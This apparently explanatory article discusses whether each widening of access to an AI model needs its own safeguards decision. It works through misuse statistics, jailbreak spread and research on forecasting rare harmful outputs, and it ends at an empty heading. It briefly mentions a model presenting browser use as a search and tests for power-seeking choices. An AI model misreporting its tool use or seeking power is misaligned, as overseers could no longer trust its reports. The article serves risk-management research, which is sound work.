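# Staged rollouts of AI models: does each widening of access need its own safeguards decision?

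## What is a staged rollout, and when does one step count as a new deployment?

A staged rollout releases one AI model or product to successively wider groups of users, or with successively more functions. A developer might open a new model to a few hundred invited testers in March, to paying subscribers in May and to anyone with an account in July. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, describes rollouts as usually starting with a small, selected group and then expanding to a wider user base. At the start the model runs only on hosted servers, so the developer can update or withdraw every copy if something goes wrong. Irene Solaiman writes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the time between stages lets developers watch for malicious users and study potential harms before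 more people get access.

Some models can help users do serious damage, for instance by finding flaws in computer systems or troubleshooting work on a biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, many developers therefore formally decide whether their safeguards are good enough. It is less clear whether a decision made for a few hundred testers also covers the millions of people who get access later, or whether each widening of access is a new deployment that needs its own decision.

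### Five kinds of step

A step is one widening of access. There are five common kinds, and a single launch can combine several of them.

- From limited preview to general availability. A limited preview is an early release to a restricted group, which the developer selects by invitation, vetting or quota. General availability means that anyone who accepts the terms and pays any price can use the model. In June 2026 OpenAI confined its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration and said it expected broader availability within weeks, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).
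- From paid to free. A subscriber leaves a payment record. A free user may need only an email address, which makes it easier for someone the developer has banned to come back.
- From API to consumer app. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to the model, so a business customer usually stands between the model and the public. A consumer app such as ChatGPT removes that intermediary. The step can also run the other way, from app to API.
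- From one region to another, which usually brings new languages and new laws.
- From vetted to unvetted users. Some developers withhold certain functions from the public and give them only to people they have checked, such as professional security researchers. This arrangement is called trusted access. The model itself may have been on general sale for months before the developer drops the check.

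Publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters anyone can use to run a copy, widens access further than any of these steps, and the developer cannot undo it. Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 before releasing the weights, but by Solaiman's account, somebody leaked them 12 days later. The developer can still stop or reverse the five kinds of step above, so a second or third decision about them can do some good.

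### Safety frameworks and who decides

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model is at the High level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Before OpenAI deploys a model at either level, the model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's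 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

A safeguards determination is the recorded decision that the safeguards in place make a given deployment acceptably safe. Whoever makes it also accepts the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. The developer's executives typically decide, on the advice of an internal safety body. At OpenAI, staff first compile a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur in the given deployment, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk is left. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that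 decision, and the board can reverse it. No outside body has a vote, although the group may ask independent experts for an opinion.

The public learns about all this mainly from the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards, which developers call a system card or a model card. OpenAI's system cards also include summaries of evaluations that outside organisations carried out before deployment.

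In its framework, OpenAI lists three kinds of claim that can support a determination about malicious users: they cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will catch them in time, or the people with access are trustworthy. It includes "iterated deployment to wider user groups" as a safeguard under the third claim. A staged rollout can therefore be part of the reason a developer judged a deployment safe, and each widening of access weakens that reason.

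### One model under three rules

Three rules could govern the later steps. Under a one-time rule, one safeguards decision before the first release covers every later step. Under an every-step rule, each step needs its own decision. Under a material-change rule, the developer makes a new decision only when a step undermines the reasons for the last one.

Suppose a model has crossed its developer's threshold for help with biological weapons. The developer releases it to 500 vetted testers, then to 2 million paying subscribers, then to 50 million free users, without changing the model. It relies on three safeguards: identity checks on the testers, a filter that flags one request in 10,000 as dangerous, and a team that can review 5,000 flagged requests a day. The testers send 10,000 requests a day, which produces one flag. The subscribers send 20 million a day, which produces 2,000 flags, and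 the team can review them all. The free users add 200 million requests and 20,000 flags a day, which is more than the team can review.

| Rule | Testers | Subscribers | Free users | Determinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Every-step | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Material-change | Yes | If the step undermines the recorded grounds | If the step undermines the recorded grounds | 1 to 3 |

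The effect of the one-time rule depends on which deployment the developer assessed. If it judged the safeguards for 500 vetted people, it probably relied heavily on the identity checks. Nobody then has to notice that the checks are gone at the second step, or that reviewers fall behind by 17,000 requests a day at the third. If the developer instead judged the safeguards for 50 million free users from the start, the rule is rather strict, because the filter and the review team must be good enough for the general public before the first tester logs in. Even then, the developer would have no duty to reconsider when it learns something new, such as a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's refusals) that testers discover in the second month.

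The every-step rule gives the developer a chance to catch both the missing identity checks and the overloaded reviewers. But an API launch and two new regions would raise the number of determinations from three to six, and executives who sign that many may stop reading them closely. Someone also has to decide how small a step can be. If the developer admits the free users in fifty batches of a million and compares each batch only with the one before, each adds 400 flags a day and none looks alarming. Subscribers could also grow from 2 million to 10 million under the same terms without any new step, and their flags alone would reach 10,000 a day, twice what the team can handle.

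Under the material-change rule, the number of determinations depends on what the developer wrote down the first time. If the record relies on the identity checks, the move to subscribers undermines it and the developer must decide again. If the second record states that the team can review 5,000 flags a day, the move to free users requires a third determination. A developer that had already hired enough reviewers for the free users, and had relied on nothing specific to subscribers, could stop at two. If the record states only that the safeguards are adequate, no step will undermine it, so the developer decides only once, as under the one-time rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, comes close to the kind of record the rule needs. Under it, OpenAI documents why it considers the risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable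 conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Even with a good record, the rule has two weaknesses. The person who judges whether a change is material usually works for the company that wants to launch, and the rule, like the every-step rule, does not cover growth between steps.

The material-change rule and the every-step rule are also similar. Under the material-change rule, someone still has to compare each step with the record of the earlier decision to know whether the step undermines its grounds. If that person writes down the comparison, signs it and can stop the launch, the comparison is hard to distinguish from a short determination. Much of the disagreement is then about how much work each step should require and who can block it.

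OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it advances to the next stage. The stages are research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. All three audiences of the invented model belong to external deployment. OpenAI's rule may therefore differ from the every-step rule, since it could allow the moves from testers to subscribers and from subscribers to free users without separate reviews.

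### Deciding again, testing again, publishing again

When people ask whether a developer "reassessed" a model before a wider launch, they may be asking whether the developer made a new decision, ran new tests or published a new report. A developer can do any one of these without the others.

A new decision can rely on old tests. When the invented model moves to subscribers, the biology test results from the first release still apply because the model is the same. The executives can reread those results, consider whether the filter is enough now that the identity checks are gone, and record their decision. OpenAI allows for something like this, noting that many safeguards carry over from one deployment to another, so most deployments may need few new safeguards and little extra stress-testing.

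A developer can also keep testing a model without making a new decision. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better tools and methods for getting results out of it. A developer might therefore rerun its tests every quarter and call its executives together only if the results changed.

Publishing a document is also separate from making a safeguards decision. A developer may revise a system card to correct a figure or add an outside evaluator's findings without reconsidering its safeguards. It may also make a decision without publishing it. OpenAI commits to documenting internally what the Safety Advisory Group receives and decides, but its promise to inform the public covers "major deployments" and allows it to redact or summarise. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude that OpenAI did not reconsider its safeguards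 for a free tier just because they find no new system card, and a new card does not prove that it did unless the card gives the reasoning for the new audience.

### A wider audience or a changed model

A product name can also hide whether a developer is widening access to the same model or releasing a changed one under that name. Software engineers use the word "staged" for releasing a changed model too. *Towards Enterprise-Ready AI Deployments* (2019) describes canary deployment, in which a company routes a small percentage of its traffic to a new version of a model. The product's users can stay the same while the model changes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains a third kind of staged release, in which OpenAI released successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 during 2019.

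Whether the model itself has changed affects which earlier evidence still applies. If the model is unchanged, earlier results about its capabilities still hold, except that better methods might now get more out of it, and the main uncertainty is whether the safeguards suit the new users. If the developer has changed the model, the capability results may be out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the deployments it covers. One entry is for significant changes in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) or adding significant features. Another is for updated or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A distilled model is usually a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one.

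A developer can widen access and introduce a new model at the same time. To save money, it might serve free users a distilled copy of the model that subscribers use. The copy may be less capable and so less dangerous, but the developer would still have to check that it refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original. New functions are harder to classify. Adding web browsing counts as a step here because it widens what users can do without changing the model's weights. But tests that the developer ran without browsing do not show what the model can do with it.

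## What changes about risk when more people get access?

Giving more people access to a model can increase risk even if the model doesn't change. More people make more attempts to misuse it, and the new users may differ from the earlier ones or get functions that the earlier ones lacked. The developer's review team also has more flagged requests to read, and access becomes harder to withdraw. The number of attempts is the easiest of these changes to calculate.

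### More accounts, more attempts

Let p be the probability that one account gets seriously harmful help from the model in its first year, and let n be the number of accounts. If p is the same for every account, the expected number of cases is np. Each account has a chance of 1 − p of causing no case. If the accounts are independent of each other, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, the results are:

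| Accounts | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | near certainty |

If a developer accepts a 1% chance of a case in the preview and wants to keep that chance at 1% with 100 million accounts, its safeguards would have to be 10,000 times as reliable, lowering p to one in 10 billion.

If the expected number of cases among a million accounts is one, there is still a 37% chance of none. In a footnote, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats an average of one harmful output a day as if it meant at least one every day. The expected count is close to the chance of at least one case only when that count is far below 1.

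Accounts are not really independent either, because people share jailbreaks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a working jailbreak spreads online, which would raise p to one in 10,000, and that p is otherwise zero. On average, p is still one in a million, and the expected number of cases from a million accounts is still one. But there is now a 99% chance of no cases and a 1% chance of about a hundred. The developer could see no cases for months before the jailbreak appears.

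People can also try more than once. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Wording also made a large difference. The researchers had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each request, much as different users might phrase the same question. Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but about a one-in-five chance with the most dangerous rewording of that request. A larger audience will try more wordings, and users can find a weakness without looking for one.

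### What a clean preview can rule out

Suppose a developer runs a preview with 10,000 accounts and finds no misuse. If each of n accounts independently has probability p of misuse, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. For 10,000 accounts, the bound is about 0.03%.

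For 10,000 accounts the bound is 3 in 10,000. If that rate held among 100 million accounts, there would be 30,000 cases. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower, but a clean preview does little to separate the possibilities:

| True value of p | Chance that a preview of 10,000 is clean | Expected cases among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
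| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |

To lower the bound to one expected case among 100 million accounts, the developer would need a preview of 300 million accounts with no cases, which is three times the size of the release.

Drug regulators have the same problem, since a trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes the rule of three as the required way to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. The rule also works for subgroups. If only 200 of the 10,000 preview accounts used the model in Hindi and none of them showed a problem, the upper limit for Hindi speakers is 1.5%, which is too high to be reassuring.

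Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. These questions matter even more for misuse, because people who misuse a model try to hide it. If the developer would notice only one case in ten, the bound becomes 3/(0.1n), and the 30,000 possible cases become 300,000. Similarly, if the preview lasts a month and risk builds up evenly over time, a year of general availability allows twelve times as many cases as the simple calculation gives.

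### Why vetting breaks the calculation

The rule of three applies only if later users resemble earlier ones, and in a vetted preview the developer deliberately selects early users who differ from later ones.

We can write p as hs, where h is the share of accounts whose holders want to do harm and s is the chance that such a person gets the help they want. Vetting lowers h, while refusals and filters lower s. If vetting works perfectly, h is zero and there will be no misuse in the preview, even with the filter switched off. Suppose the developer then opens the model to 100 million unvetted accounts, and one in 1,000 belongs to someone hostile. If the safeguards fail against half of these 100,000 people, there will be 50,000 cases, above the assumed limit of 30,000. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer can count the trustworthiness of users as a safeguard, but a clean record among trustworthy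 users is poor evidence of how well the filter will work once it has to replace vetting.

A vetted preview can still produce evidence about s if the developer asks the testers to attack the model. The developer should then count attacks instead of accounts. If 1,000 serious attacks all fail, the rule of three puts s below about 0.3%. At that rate, there would be at most about 300 cases if each of the 100,000 hostile users made one similar attack. This estimate assumes the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

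Even without hostile users, a failure rate depends on what people ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The researchers' estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates for real deployments. These failures waste computing power and are not misuse, but the same caution applies whenever a developer measures a failure rate on one audience and uses it for another.

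### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can learn more from a small test by recording how close the model came to failing, as well as whether it failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Jones and colleagues start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a particular harmful behaviour in answer to it. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but trying it once will almost always produce a refusal. Most queries in a test have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have larger ones. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries.

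To do this, they convert each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises as q rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight-line relationship among the highest scores. If one query in n scores above ψ, then log(1/n) is roughly aψ + b, where a and b are constants and a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

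In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.1%. These correspond to scores of about −2 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If that trend continues, the score reaches −0.5 at one query in 100,000, which is an elicitation probability of about 19%. The developer probably saw no failure when it asked each query once, yet it can expect a release with 100,000 queries to include one that produces the failure about a fifth of the time.

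To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would help with harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out instructions. The researchers then made forecasts from small samples, mostly of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of the tests, a failure meant that the model produced one specific sentence of instructions, because calculating the probability of a fixed sentence takes little computation.

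When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output, using the formula above but with a separate probability for each query. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful output.

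These forecasts are much better than guessing, but a safeguards decision based on them would need wide margins. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. They predicted whether at least one query would produce it more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct. They also tested 100,000 ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, to see whether any made Claude choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by an average of only 0.05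 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries. More importantly for staged rollouts, Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small beta tests, but a beta test with vetted users would supply the wrong queries, for the reasons above. They also suggest that developers keep updating the forecast after release. This is more promising, because it could also detect risk from growth within a tier, when access has not been widened.

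### Later tests of the method

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

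The researchers' explanation applies to previews. If a kind of query is common enough to appear in the deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the line fitted to the test results describes only the ordinary queries. They showed this with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. Of the experiments here, this one is closest to a preview with well-behaved users followed by a public release.

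Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their main tests, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To correct for a change in the kind of query, the training also needs samples of the later queries, which a developer that has served only vetted testers may not have.

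Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the reliance on one fixed harmful sentence. They estimate the chance of any harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They then accurately predicted the worst cases among unseen queries. However, they randomly assigned 30% of one collection of queries to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment, so the deployment was less than three times the size of the test and had the same kinds of query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate individual rare events, which could make the inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts more precise.

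A developer that already has a public product can replay old traffic to estimate how often a new model will give bad replies after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one from the new model. They then compared the rate of bad replies in this test with the rate after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was an estimate 21 times too low, for how often the model used the browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

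This work also contains some evidence that a change of audience can matter less than the password game suggests. Williams and colleagues found that differences between old and new conversations would have caused errors of at most about 2.5 times if the simulation had been otherwise perfect. Using WildChat conversations instead of recent ChatGPT traffic raised the average error only from 1.75 times to 2.44 times. But these figures concern fairly common faults in conversations with users of public chatbots. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so a service with 200 million messages a day could have almost 1,000 such cases daily without the simulation detecting any. Williams and colleagues also left out API and business traffic, so their results are little help in judging a step from app to API.

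### Functions, review capacity and withdrawal

Some steps that widen access also change what users can do. Jones and colleagues measured higher probabilities of harmful output when they assumed that an attacker could write the opening words of the model's answer. A developer can offer that function through an API and leave it out of a consumer app. An API also lets a user send the same request 10,000 times with a script, which few people would do by hand. New tools also complicate forecasts because, as OpenAI acknowledges, past traffic may not match how people use a model after a tool is added.

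Review capacity does not automatically grow with the number of users. In the earlier example, the team could read fewer than one in four flagged requests once the free tier opened. If the team picks requests at random, a dangerous one that a reviewer would certainly have seen before the opening will probably go unread afterward, so risk can grow faster than the number of users. Sorting flags by severity helps if the sorting is reliable. Raising the threshold for flagging shortens the queue, but some dangerous requests will then go unflagged.

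A new region can strain the review team even if it adds few users. A filter that works well in English may miss the same request in Tagalog, and a reviewer who cannot read Tagalog cannot correct the mistake. Local law may also differ on what user data the developer may keep for investigations and on what content is illegal, so an output that was acceptable in the first country can count as harmful in the second.

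The developer can usually end a preview with a message to a few hundred people. After general availability, businesses may have built products on the model and subscribers may have paid for a year, so a shutdown costs more and executives may hesitate. Delay also does more harm. Suppose a jailbreak spreads, one user in 1,000 tries it each day, and the developer needs two days to block it. The jailbreak would be used once among 500 testers, but 100,000 times among 50 million users. The developer can close the accounts afterwards, but can't take back what the users learned.

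### Steps that change little, and the benefits of wider access

Multiplying the current share of hostile accounts by the number of new accounts can overstate the risk added by widening access. A determined attacker who can afford a subscription probably already has one. Suppose 200 of 2 million subscribers are hostile, and a free tier adds 50 million users, 300 of them hostile. The audience becomes 26 times as large, but the number of hostile accounts becomes only 2.5 times as large. Free tiers may also have lower quotas and fewer functions, so each hostile account may be able to do less. A launch in a neighbouring country with the same language and similar laws might change little except the volume of requests, and if the review team can handle the increase, the old safeguards decision may still hold.

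The benefits of wider access should be weighed alongside its risks. A model that finds software flaws can help software maintainers, many of whom would never qualify for a small preview. If attackers can already use a comparable model from another developer, restricting this one may hurt defenders more than attackers.

More users also find more faults. If one user in 100,000 would run into a particular fault, a preview with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of exposing it, while a release to a million users is almost certain to. Developers are most likely to hear about faults that annoy honest users, who have a reason to report them. Someone who finds a way to get help with a weapon has good reason to keep it secret.

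The table sets out what each kind of step typically changes. Individual launches will differ, especially in the functions they include.

| Step | Number of attempts | Mix of users | Functions | Review capacity | Withdrawing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview to general availability | Large rise | Strangers join selected testers | Often the same, with higher quotas | Many more flags | Harder once customers depend on the model |
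| Paid to free | Large rise in accounts, perhaps with fewer requests each | Weaker identity signal without a payment record | Often fewer | Many more flags | Simple to close the tier, hard to keep banned users out |
| API to consumer app | More people, less automation | General public in place of business customers | New app features, fewer technical controls | Loss of the business customer's own checks | Direct control of the app, but more people to cut off |
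| One region to another | Depends on the size of the market | New languages and habits of use | Local law may restrict some functions | Filters and reviewers must handle new languages and local law | Regional blocking is possible, though some users will get round it |
| Vetted to unvetted users | Small or large rise | Hostile users can now join | Restricted functions reach the public | Harder to tell professional work from misuse | The developer can restore the check but cannot undo earlier use |

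## What does the research on staged release recommend?

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months in 2019, and several later papers on staged release discuss that case. At each stage, OpenAI released a larger model that anyone could download. Developers today usually keep one model on their own servers and let more people use it over time, so the lessons of GPT-2 apply only in part.

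### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was an OpenAI language model that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only the smallest version, because people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it published the next size up and, as MIT Technology Review reported, switched to what it called a "staged release".

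| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The full model might be misused |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could build something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Research with partners on misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Text only slightly more credible than before, no strong evidence of misuse, and the wish to complete a test case |

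The intervals between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In May the company listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could use each model size, how soon others might copy it, signs of real use and the demand for beneficial uses. It did not weight these factors and said it was still uncertain about some of them.

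Four research institutions studied the models between releases. Cornell University researchers asked people to judge news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. Cornell later rated the credibility of the models' output out of 10, giving the 355-million-parameter model 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

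OpenAI also studied whether software could detect the model's text. In August it wrote that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. The gap matters because most text online is written by people. If a website checks a million human-written posts, a detector that is wrong about 5% of them wrongly flags 50,000, while one with an error rate of 0.1% flags 1,000. By November OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low for use without other checks.

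Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and concluded that extremist groups could do the same. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. People ran GPT-2 on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see their prompts, so finding no cases in nine months was weaker evidence against misuse than it would have been for a hosted service.

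OpenAI's reasons for the last release were not very strong. It said the credibility results made it more inclined to publish, because the full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the previous one. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the model from May, so the small increases added up, as with the fifty batches of free users in the earlier example. The detector's accuracy was also still far below what OpenAI had called for in August. That month, the company had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million model could change its plans, but it did not specify which findings or how much misuse would be enough.

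### What the delay achieved

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Toby Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious actor could download a model similar to the full one. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which did slightly worse than the original on most measures. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release the full version, so OpenAI did not fully control its own schedule.

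One copy of GPT-2 stayed private only because others persuaded its builder not to publish it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent a few hundred hours building it with free computing power from Google that he valued at $43,000. He announced in June that he would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI staff told him how propagandists might use it, which did not fully convince him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, argued that the direct harm would be small but that AI researchers needed to get used to caution before they built something more dangerous. Leahy agreed. His copy turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so publishing it might have done little harm.

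Some of OpenAI's staff had the same motive. The senior employee said that withholding GPT-2 was also symbolic, a departure from publishing everything by default. A delay of a few months could be worthwhile as practice for later models, even if GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless.

Other researchers objected that the delay hurt defenders. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of a paper on a similar model called Grover, told Shevlane that withholding a model was more dangerous than releasing it, because researchers who can't study it can't prepare for attackers getting one. At first he kept the largest Grover model from the public, but he gave it to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names online. OpenAI responded by sharing the larger GPT-2 models with selected partners, which was safer but left out most of the researchers who might have found a defence.

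Shevlane also points out that people can misuse a larger model in ways that a smaller one does not allow, since otherwise there would be no reason to delay the larger one. Months without misuse of the 355-million-parameter model were therefore weak evidence of what people would do with the full model. In a modern rollout, the model usually stays the same, and the developer instead lacks evidence about the new users.

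### Access that developers can take back

Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposes that developers offer controlled use of a model at arm's length instead of publishing it. The developer restricts what people may do with the model and prevents them from modifying it to get round the restrictions. His thesis develops the idea with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered through an API. The owner can switch off a model behind an API but cannot take back a downloaded copy. Shevlane argues that because each step is reversible, the developer can offer its largest model immediately and adjust the permitted uses as it learns more.

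Structured access lets a developer revisit its decision after release, but a developer could take this as a reason to decide less carefully the first time. Deciding less carefully is reasonable for spam, where a developer can close an account after a few bad messages, but it works badly for help with a biological weapon, because a user who has the instructions no longer needs the model. Shevlane also notes that a developer may hesitate to tighten the rules because this could disrupt its customers.

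*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* places staged release on a scale of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman asks whoever controls the release to weigh considerations including misuse, unequal performance for different groups and how easily outsiders can audit the system, but she sets no threshold for any of them that must be met before the next stage. She says staged release takes place over a predetermined period with no standard length, and that serious research into social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

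Fixing the length of a limited release in advance fits poorly with basing the decision to widen access on evidence. Once a developer has announced a date for general availability, the launch goes ahead unless bad findings change the plan, whereas an evidence rule would delay it until the findings were good. The limited release also has to last long enough for the research. OpenAI expected its limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to last only weeks, which is the low end of Solaiman's estimate of the time needed to research social effects.

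Later publications use the term for widening access to a single model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, defines staged release as giving more people access to a model over time. Auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, might get access before the public does. Experts can use each stage to examine how people use the model and to add safety measures. This description allows for a new safeguards decision at each stage but does not require one.

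*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses a more selective option, in which a developer could give the public a version of the model without a dangerous capability and give vetted users a version that has it. A simple jailbreak would not restore the missing capability, but it might unlock one that the public model had and only refused to use. The developer would still have to decide how to separate the two versions and how to review applications for access. The researchers suggest using staged deployment to collect data for these choices, fix problems and gain confidence in the system before giving more people a more capable model. They describe access control for AI as a field that is still emerging.

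### When the next stage is publication

The clearest condition for moving to the next stage of release applies to publishing model weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* suggests that developers first offer a model through an API, to trusted partners or the public, and look for dangerous features. They can then publish the weights if they are confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The paper recommends widening access to a hosted model gradually but sets no similar condition for doing so.

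It makes sense to be stricter about releasing weights, since the developer can't recall them. But a period of API access doesn't fully test whether they are safe to release. Solaiman notes that people who download a model can more easily weaken or disable its safety controls, and are harder to monitor. A model that refused every dangerous request through an API might comply after a few hours of fine-tuning. Before publishing weights, a developer would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because API use can't show how it behaves without them.

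*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) includes a looser version of the same sequence, suggested by one interviewee. A developer would first publish research papers and the general design, then offer an API or a website for trying the model, and finally release the weights once people understand its safety better. That last condition is reasonable but hard to apply, because safety researchers nearly always understand a model better after six months, even if they have learned that it's dangerous.

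### Who gets access first

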